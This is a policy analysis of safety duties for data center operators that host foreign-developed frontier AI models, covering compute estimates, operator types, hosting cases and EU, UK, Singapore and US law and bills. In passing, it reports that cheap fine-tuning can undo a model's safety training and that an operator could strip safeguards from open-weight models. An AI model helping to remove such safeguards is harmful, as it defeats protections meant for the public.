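# Safety duties for data center operators that host foreign-developed frontier AI models

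## Who hosts a foreign model, and what the host can see and control

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. It runs on large numbers of specialised chips in a data center. The company that trained the model is its developer. The developer often does not own the chips or the building, and instead rents them or publishes the model for other companies to run. An operator is any company that runs the facility or the computing service behind a model. A deployer is a business that puts the model to use, for example in a customer helpline, and may be a separate company from the developer and the operator.

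A model counts as foreign-developed when its developer is based outside the host state, where the machines are located. The operator can come from a third state. For example, Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, will give the Chinese company Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

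Laws on advanced AI mostly bind the developer. A host state may struggle to enforce its laws against a foreign developer, but the data center operator has machines in that state's territory. Whether the operator should therefore bear some safety duties depends a good deal on what the machines are used for and how much of that use the operator can observe.

### Training, serving and weights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To set them during training, chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and adjust all the weights slightly, repeating this over trillions of words. Serving, also called inference, uses the finished weights to answer questions and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes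 the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them private or shares them with only a few partners.

Training a model takes far more computation than producing a single answer with it. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training, and two per weight for each token when the model is answering. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run therefore takes as much computation as thirty billion such answers.

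To finish a training run within months, the developer must spread the work over many chips that keep exchanging results over very fast links. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, puts frontier training at tens of thousands of chips in one place.

Running one copy of a trained model takes only enough chips to hold the weights and answer at a tolerable speed. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case, with 2.8 trillion weights according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). At one byte per weight, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. A GB300 chip has a little under 0.3 terabytes of memory, so about ten chips could hold a copy, and they would fit easily in one server cabinet. Copies don't need to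 be connected to one another, so they can run in different buildings or countries.

Serving a model to millions of users takes many copies, which together can need a lot of computing capacity. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is reportedly the customer in a $45 billion contract for some 460 megawatts of Nscale's capacity in West Virginia, partly to run Claude over six years, according to *Bloomberg: Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic* (2026) in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. A single copy still needs little capacity, which matters for regulation because a great many sites can run a copy of a frontier model, while rather few can train one.

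### Three kinds of operator

A colocation operator rents space, power, cooling and network links to customers who bring their own servers. An infrastructure cloud provider owns the chips and rents them, usually by the hour, to customers who install and run their own software. The operator of a managed model service loads the model and sells access to its output, so customers send and receive text but have no access to the machine.

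Some companies fit more than one of these categories. *Strategic AI infrastructure* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes data centers moving from selling space and power towards contracts that price chip hours, training throughput and response times. Nscale rents out chips but is also a colocation tenant. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reports that 165 megawatts of the company's 1.37 gigawatts of running and contracted capacity are in colocation facilities. The owners of those facilities have contracts with Nscale and may never learn which developers are renting the chips. Amazon runs both an infrastructure cloud and a managed model service, Bedrock. It therefore makes more sense to attach duties to the service an operator provides in a given case than to the company as a whole.

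The best evidence on what operators can observe concerns infrastructure clouds. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that a customer can fake much of the identifying information it supplies, such as names and addresses, but can hardly fake the bill, which records the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours used. An operator can use the bill alone to calculate the most computation the customer could have performed. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, whatever software they run. The true figure will be lower because chips spend part of their time waiting.

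Operators also commonly record power draw and the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. These records can reveal what kind of job is running. Frontier training tends to show a steady load on the chips, regular exchanges between them and little traffic with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Other classifiers used only power draw, which is encouraging for colocation, where the power meter provides much of the operator's information. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud offers, and a customer can disguise a job if it accepts some loss of speed. A five percent error rate is also high if each false alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

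Infrastructure clouds are typically designed so that the operator cannot inspect customers' code or data, which limits what it can do as well as what it can see. Heim and colleagues judged it easy to cut off an account, which providers do routinely. As of 2024, they considered it impossible to cut off one particular model without looking into the customer's code or data, though they thought further technical work might change that.

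Their study excludes managed model services from its definition of a provider and does not treat colocation separately. The table entries below for both are therefore mostly inferences from who owns which machine and who runs which software.

| | Colocation | Infrastructure cloud | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it observe…** | | | |
| Contract and identity | The tenant, which may be a cloud with customers of its own | The account holder, with payment details and internet addresses | The buyer of answers; also the developer, if the two have a contract |
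| Billing | Space and power | Chip type, number of chips, hours | Amount of text processed for each customer |
| Power draw | Yes, at the meter | Yes | Yes, if it owns the machines |
| Network traffic | Volume in and out, if it supplies the link | Volume in and out, and between machines | Volume and content of requests |
| Chip use | No | Often | Yes |
| Which model is running | Only if the tenant discloses it | Only by inspecting the customer's code or data | Yes |
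| Prompts and outputs | No | No, by design | They pass through its software, though privacy terms may limit what it reads or keeps |
| **Can it…** | | | |
| Cut power or network | Yes, but everything on the same supply stops | Yes, machine by machine | Yes, if it owns the machines; otherwise it can stop its own software |
| Suspend an account | It can end the lease or disconnect the tenant | Yes | Yes, one customer at a time |
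| Delete a model | No; the disks belong to the tenant | It can wipe a customer's storage, but not pick out one model | Yes, its own copy only |

Amazon's content filters apply automatically to the Kimi models on Bedrock and screen for harmful material and for prompts that try to subvert the model, according to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), an article that reads much like a company announcement. A cloud provider that only rents out the same chips could not install such a filter without taking over part of its customer's software.

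### Three hosting arrangements

What a host can see and control depends on the kind of operator it is and on its relation to the foreign developer. Three arrangements serve as test cases for that relation.

**Case A: a foreign developer runs its own closed model on rented capacity.** The weights are on someone else's machines, but the developer runs the software, sees how people use the model, and can correct or withdraw it. The operator leases out space or provides cloud infrastructure, and sees little of this.

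The clearest example is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building within a five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes G42 as leading a consortium with American partners. OpenAI's U.S. data center venture is also called Stargate, and *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, lists OpenAI among the foreign companies on which the Gulf projects depend. If OpenAI serves its closed models there, an Emirati company will host an American model that it cannot inspect.

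The timing is uncertain. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected that year, but the UAE has been revising its plans for the campus since the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Moonshot already has a similar arrangement. It runs its worldwide service partly on Amazon's data centers in several regions, according to IT168. But Moonshot's weights are public, so Amazon doesn't have to keep them secret.

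**In Case B, a local operator serves a foreign open-weight model and has no contract with the developer.** The operator downloads the weights, loads them onto its chips and sells the answers. It can observe nearly everything, while the developer observes nothing and cannot correct or withdraw the copy.

By 30 July 2026, Microsoft's cloud customers could use Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the company's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). They had access through Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others. Four weeks later, Moonshot was still in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Money Network. Microsoft's platform therefore carried the model before Microsoft and Moonshot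 had agreed on a revenue share, although Fireworks may have had its own terms with Moonshot.

In September, however, Amazon's Bedrock began serving K3 under a revenue-sharing deal with the model's developer, as the Chinese reporter 吕 (2026) wrote in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. An operator with such a deal at least has someone to ask about the model's testing and known faults, while an operator without one has only the weights and whatever documents the developer published.

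K3's size also limits who can host it, and far more companies could host a smaller open-weight model. Ten chips may hold a copy of K3, but serving many users at once takes much more hardware. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, stresses that deployment at scale still needs substantial hardware. Analysts quoted by China Money Network expect most companies to struggle to run K3 themselves, which leads them to use the large cloud providers.

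**In Case C, a foreign developer trains a new model on rented chips.** The operator sees one customer using a great deal of computing power for weeks or months. There is no finished model to test, and there are no user prompts to log.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). That remains an allegation, but training in Southeast Asia seems to be common. Data center professionals quoted in 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (August 2026) said that many Chinese companies train their models in rented facilities there and serve them at home, because serving demands less of the hardware.

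The United States has since announced a rule against such remote access. That same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

An operator may not know at first whether it is in case A or case C. Moonshot reportedly asked European data centers mainly about capacity for serving but also about training clusters, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The same rented chips can do either job, and a customer can switch from one to the other during a lease.

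### Rules on models and rules on facilities

A rule on models applies because of what a model is or can do, and it usually puts the duty on the developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, included a rule of this type, which required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation. A rule on facilities applies because of what is on the site, whether or not the site is used to train a frontier model. For example, the European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, and Heim and colleagues list data traffic and waste heat among the figures they must report. Clifford Chance describes other rules on facilities, including screening of foreign investors in European data centers and requirements in China, Indonesia and Vietnam to keep certain data in the country.

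Each type of rule has a gap when the model is foreign. A rule on models applies to the company that knows the model best, but that company is abroad in cases A and C, and has no control over the copy in question in case B. A rule on facilities applies to a company within the host state's reach, but an order that every large data center test the models inside it would bind colocation landlords who cannot tell what their tenants are running.

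Heim and colleagues propose a middle course in which providers of computing power secure, record, verify and enforce on the regulator's behalf, but they developed it for infrastructure clouds. For the wider range of operators, the questions are which duties concerning a model, if any, a state should place on the host, and whether the host can see and control enough to carry them out in cases A, B and C.

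## What current law and recent bills ask of operators

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on having companies carry out and publish safety frameworks. These documents explain how a company identifies and limits the dangers of its models. Only a company that knows a model well can write one, which helps explain why these laws bind developers. The laws apply to a data center operator only if it meets the definition of the regulated role, and most operators don't.

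### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include frontier language models. The chapter's duties fall on the provider. Under Article 3, a provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark, for payment or for free. Every provider must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it.

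If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to protect the infrastructure concerns data centers most directly, but it falls on the provider. In case A, where a foreign developer runs its closed model on rented machines, the developer has to obtain that protection through its contract with the operator.

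A colocation landlord doesn't develop or supply models, so it is not a provider. An infrastructure cloud whose customer installs the model is not a provider either. A managed model service comes closer to being one because it sells the model's answers, but it did not develop the model. In one example, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer that uploads a model to another company's online repository as the provider. By the same logic, Moonshot AI remains the provider of Kimi K3 when Amazon sells access to it on Bedrock.

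The Act defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority". A bank that uses K3 to answer its helpline is a deployer. Amazon would be one too if it used K3 for its own customer service, but when it sells access to the model, the deployers are mostly its customers. Deployers' main duties cover high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the disclosure of AI-generated content. None of these duties requires a deployer to find out whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

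EU product law usually gives importers of foreign goods some of the manufacturer's duties. The AI Act has importers and distributors of AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, but not of models, and their duties apply only to high-risk systems. A model provider outside the EU must instead appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation and deals with the Commission's AI Office. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. A cloud company could act as a foreign developer's representative but is not obliged to.

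The chapter also applies only to models on the EU market, wherever the machines are. If a Chinese developer trains a model in a Finnish data center and sells it only in Asia, the Act gives neither the developer nor the Finnish operator any duty concerning it. Case C can therefore take place inside the EU without the main European law on frontier models applying.

### How an operator becomes a provider

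Under the Commission's guidelines, an operator that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its documentation duties cover only the modification. Foreign developers often don't disclose how much computation they used for training. If the operator can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models.

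Few operators will use a third of a model's original training compute to modify it. In April 2025 Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided and to produce less harmful output. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each token. At six operations per active weight and token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for a modification would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Microsoft's model card lists some 460,000 training examples. Even at 5,000 tokens each, the retraining would have taken only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of the amount that would make Microsoft the provider.

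The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification affects its safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could undo much of its safety training. An operator could likewise remove the safeguards from an open-weight model while staying far below the one-third computation threshold.

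Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds its model into an AI system and offers that system there, that company becomes the model's provider. Tencent's licence for several of its open-weight Hunyuan models, for example, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A European operator that built a chatbot on one of these models would be using the model without a licence and would take on the full duties of a provider, including summarising training data it has never seen.

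The operator's legal position is less clear if it sells only API access to such a model and leaves customers to build the chatbot. The guidelines refer to building the model into a system, which a managed model service may never do. The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

### Developers under the state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

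None of the three kinds of operator trains the models it hosts, so hosting them does not make it a frontier developer under SB 53. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which Amazon does when it sells access to K3. But the duties that come with deployment apply only to frontier developers. An operator that fine-tunes a foreign model does not become a frontier developer either, unless it uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself.

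Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act now follows much of California's wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Under that wording, running a foreign model on a server in the state could be enough to bring it under the law. The duties would still fall on whoever trained the model, and New York would have to enforce them abroad.

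The Illinois law, SB 315, appears to work in the same way. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related statutes. The summary explains a federal bill that would have overridden state rules of this type, and it describes those rules as obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

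A revenue threshold can exempt the foreign developer too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. Under the draft, a company would need more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. If a well-funded laboratory with few paying customers trained a frontier model abroad, neither the laboratory nor the company hosting the model would have duties under the bill.

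Some of the largest operators, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also train their own models. If one of those models passes the threshold, the company is a frontier developer and must report on that model. Its developer duties don't cover the foreign models it hosts, even if they run on the same machines as its own.

### Cybersecurity law for facilities

Operators have legal duties as operators, mostly under cybersecurity law. In the EU, these duties come from the NIS2 directive of 2022, which member states apply through national legislation. NIS2 lists cloud computing services and data center services separately, so it covers all three kinds of operator. A data center service houses and runs other people's computing equipment, along with the power and cooling, which describes colocation well. A company's in-house data center doesn't count. The directive generally applies to companies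 with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets, and it can cover some smaller ones.

These companies must manage the risks to their networks and computers with measures that include backups, access control, incident handling and supplier checks. They must also report significant incidents to the authorities. The maximum fine for cloud and data center companies is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

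An event at a data center counts as an incident under NIS2 if it compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If thieves copy a closed model's weights from a cloud provider's disks, they breach confidentiality, and the provider may well have to report the theft. If a customer uses the same model to plan an attack on a hospital, the provider has no incident under NIS2 because its machines have worked as intended, though the hospital may have one.

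NIS2 requires an operator to consider the security of the products and services it buys from direct suppliers. In cases A and C, the developer is the operator's customer rather than its supplier. The developer resembles a supplier only in case B, where the operator downloads the weights and runs them itself, but without a contract the two have no direct relationship. A cautious operator would still check the downloaded files for malicious code, but this would not test what the model can do.

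The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. British rules already covered cloud services. As introduced, the bill would extend them to data centers with at least one megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to take proportionate security measures and report incidents, with maximum fines of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers could also issue directions to protect national security when there is a threat to networks and information systems, but nothing in the bill depends on a model's capabilities.

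Singapore, a major host state in Asia, amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover cloud computing and data center services, which it calls "foundational digital infrastructure". The Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a provider whose failure would disrupt a large number of businesses or organisations in Singapore. A designated provider must follow codes of practice and report incidents. The law addresses disruptions like the one in October 2023, when a cooling fault at an Equinix data center interrupted services at the banks DBS and Citibank and about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed.

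None of these three regimes bases any duty on what a model can do. They protect the machines and the people who rely on them, so an operator can host a dangerous model and still comply, provided the machines are well protected and run without interruption. A rule about models could build on these regimes, however, since the regulator knows who the operators are and the operators already have staff and procedures for reporting to it.

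### Two bills with duties for whoever runs the machines

Legislators have twice proposed imposing duties related to frontier models on the companies that hold the computing power. The more detailed attempt was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. Most of it concerned developers, but one section applied to any "person that operates a computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

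The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which at first meant one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator needed written policies and procedures to do six things:

1. Obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, and the email address and telephone contact used to verify who it was.
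2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Check the information again, and repeat the assessment, before each further use on that scale by the same customer.
4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the machines, with dates and times.
5. Keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.
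6. Have the ability to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models.

An infrastructure cloud provider could meet most of these requirements with the billing and access records it already keeps. The bill did not require the provider to read customers' code, test models or judge whether they were safe. The provider did not have to turn away a customer who planned to train a covered model, and it had to disclose the plan only if the Attorney General asked. The duties were the same for foreign and domestic customers.

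The section fit case C, in which a foreign developer trains on rented chips. It applied to case A only if the developer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and then the shutdown duty covered serving as well as training. It covered almost nothing in case B, because the operator's customers buy answers and don't rent enough chips to train anything. It was unclear how the section applied to colocation, where the landlord powers and cools the machines while the tenant runs them, because the bill didn't specify which of these counts as operating a cluster.

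The capacity threshold was also ambiguous, because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia rates a GB300 at roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and about a third of that on 8-bit numbers. The 6,000 GB300 chips that Nscale is to provide to Tencent in Indonesia would reach 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second by the 4-bit figure, just under the threshold, and 3 × 10¹⁹ by the 8-bit figure. Nvidia also publishes a higher 4-bit figure for cases where the chip can skip some of the arithmetic, which would put the same chips over the threshold.

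Operators faced modest penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced a maximum penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

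Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised it for regulating models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. This was mainly an objection to the rules for developers. The same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53 the following year and left out the cluster duties.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), a U.S. Senate bill, used the same figure of 10²⁰ operations per second to define a "covered data center". Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced it that December, and it lapsed when the Congress ended a few weeks later. Its only requirement for covered data centers as such would have been that owners report their name and the facility's location to a new office in the Department of Commerce.

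Even this short form could cause confusion in a colocation building, where a landlord owns the building and several tenants may own the machines. S.5616 defined the data center as a set of machines in one place, so each company might have believed that another had to report. The bill set fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, many times the penalty under SB 1047 for far more demanding duties.

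S.5616 would have placed more duties on infrastructure clouds, requiring them to follow federal know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. It counted a company that fine-tuned a covered model as the model's developer, however little computation the company used, so an operator that adapted a foreign model even slightly could have taken on a developer's duties. The bill was less clear about an operator that served the model unchanged. "Any person seeking to deploy" a covered model had to evaluate it and submit the results, which seems to include a cloud company, but the definition of "deploy" covered only actions by a developer. Under this wording, Moonshot would have deployed K3 by publishing the weights, but an American cloud that later sold access to the unchanged model would not have deployed it.

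### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, with five sponsors from both parties. The bill defines a frontier developer much as California does, as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with the highest revenue and spending on AI would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. The definitions include no category for companies that host models.

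An operator that also trains frontier models would have to publish a safety framework covering "each frontier model of such developer". That wording leaves out models that other companies run on the operator's platform, even if they are about as capable as the operator's own.

The July bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. In case A, an order to a foreign developer could work if the developer obeyed it. In case B, the developer has no control over the copy, and the operator that controls it is not the model's developer. Read literally, the exclusivity clause might even have stopped another federal agency from ordering the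 operator to act on the same grounds.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two other bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three a new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have replaced several of them.

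Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company can release an advanced model, in effect putting the Trump administration's current approach into law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and now have a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

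These powers concern models and the companies that make them. Their effect on hosts depends largely on what counts as releasing a model. If approval under a law like MONITOR applies only to the developer's first release, it can't keep a Chinese model out of American data centers once the developer has published the weights. If adding the model to a cloud catalogue also counts as a release, the cloud company needs approval for a model it didn't make. That would be the strongest safety duty of any operator discussed so far, even if the law never mentioned operators. A colocation landlord presumably wouldn't need approval under either reading, because it doesn't offer anyone a model.

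### Senator Warner's two bills

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a package of AI bills that keeps models and buildings apart. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) puts data centers in its opening part, on infrastructure, and the testing of frontier models in its last, on national security. (The package also includes a "SAFE AI Act", but that is a separate bill about AI-generated sexual abuse imagery.)

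The testing bill is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), S.5061. A provider must give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce. The provider must also enter the model in a public registry. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs highly, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health and safety. S.5061 is one of the few bills that set their scope by what a model can do, with no computation threshold.

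*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm King & Spalding, points out that under this bill the government couldn't veto a release or force the provider to fix anything, and the agency would only share guidance. The White House's Executive Order 14409 already invites developers to submit models up to 30 days before release.

Neither the bill's general definitions nor those in its testing section define "provider". Elsewhere the bill refers to "developers or providers", which suggests that a provider need not be the developer. A cloud company that is the first to offer a foreign open-weight model in the United States might therefore qualify. It could comply easily, since it holds the weights and the agency could download them anyway. The main burden would be waiting 21 days while other companies abroad were already selling the model. If it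 skipped the step, it would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. An infrastructure cloud hosting a foreign developer's closed model could not hand over the weights without going into its customer's storage, but in that case the developer more naturally counts as the provider.

Warner's other bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, applies to facilities with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. As King & Spalding explain, operators would report their water and electricity use, backup generation and certain land-use information, and the government would publish the reports. Negligent failures could cost $50,000 a day, and knowing failures or materially misleading reports $100,000. Contract clauses that kept the required information secret would be void.

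The disclosure rules apply whether or not a facility is used for AI. Only the tax provisions treat AI data centers differently, and they would deny a faster write-off to those without a high green-building rating. Those provisions define an AI data center as one that has at least one graphics processor and uses at least 20 percent of the facility for developing or operating AI. To file its taxes, an operator might have to calculate what share of its building is used for AI, but the bill would not require it to find out which models are running there.

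Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed another environmental bill, which would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Beyer is also a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, which would impose safety duties on AI companies.

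Apart from the American export rule on remote access to chips, the measures that single out facilities mostly do so by size:

| Measure | Smallest facility covered | What the operator or owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Report energy use and related figures |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | 1 megawatt, or 10 if only for the company's own use | Secure its systems and report incidents |
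| S.5054 (Warner) | 25 megawatts | Disclose power, water, backup generation and land use |
| Barragán and Beyer's bill | Above 50 megawatts | Report its environmental footprint |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 13 megawatts of GB300 servers by the 4-bit figure | Carry out the six duties for customers with training-scale use |
| S.5616 (lapsed) | The same capacity | Report the location and the owner's name |

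A site's size predicts its water and electricity use reasonably well, but it is a poor predictor of whether the site can run a frontier model. A GB300 chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so a copy of Kimi K3 running on ten chips needs about 20 kilowatts. Even the lowest threshold in the table corresponds to about 250 chips, enough to run 25 copies.

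## The argument for giving operators safety duties, and the objections

Current law requires almost nothing of the operator when the danger comes from a model and the machines are working normally. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) searched forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for powers to halt a system. None of those in force covers the servers a system runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply.

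The case for filling this gap with duties on operators has five premises:

1. A host state needs someone within its reach who can act on a dangerous model.
2. A foreign developer may be out of reach, or slow to respond.
3. The operator can see and control enough to help.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost in money, privacy and competition.
5. The activity won't simply move to hosts that have no such duties.

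All five have to hold for the same duty and the same operator. It might be reasonable to require a cloud provider to keep billing records even if requiring it to test its customers' models would be absurd. Both duties might be unreasonable for the landlord who rents the provider its building.

### Four roles for the operator

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for such duties. They want governments to use companies that rent out computing power as regulatory intermediaries, meaning private firms that do part of a regulator's work. Airlines already do this for aviation security, and the four roles in the proposal correspond closely to an airline's duties:

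| Role | What an airline does | What the operator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Maintains a security plan | Protects the model and the developer's data and trade secrets against theft and attack |
| Record keeper | Keeps records on passengers | Keeps high-level records of which customer used how much computing power |
| Verifier | Checks passengers' identities | Checks who the customer is and whether its use of the chips matches what it has declared |
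| Enforcer | Denies boarding for certain violations | Limits or cuts off a customer's computing power |

An operator acting as a record keeper only has to store information, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it would also use that information to check what customers say. Suppose developers must notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it is training several small models that each fall below the limit. The operator would compare that statement with the customer's pattern of use and flag any mismatch. As an enforcer, it could refuse to supply enough chips for a large run until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

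Under this scheme, operators would often keep the records themselves and give them to the state only after a violation or a lawful request, although regulators might want to hear about very large training runs immediately. The scheme would cover foreign and domestic customers, but only those using frontier-scale computing power, and developers would keep their own duties. Operators would also need supervision, through spot checks and possibly licences.

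Heim and colleagues also compare operators to banks, which keep records, verify identities and act against illicit payments under international standards on money laundering. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects that comparison in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It points out that a bank's reports are useful because the bank sees the content of a transaction, while an infrastructure cloud generally cannot see what its customers are doing. The airline comparison also has a weakness, because an airline that lets a bomber on board loses its own aircraft, while a model can cause harm on another continent without damaging the data center. An operator therefore has less reason of its own to be careful, so the law would have to give it one.

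### Whether anyone needs to act at the machines

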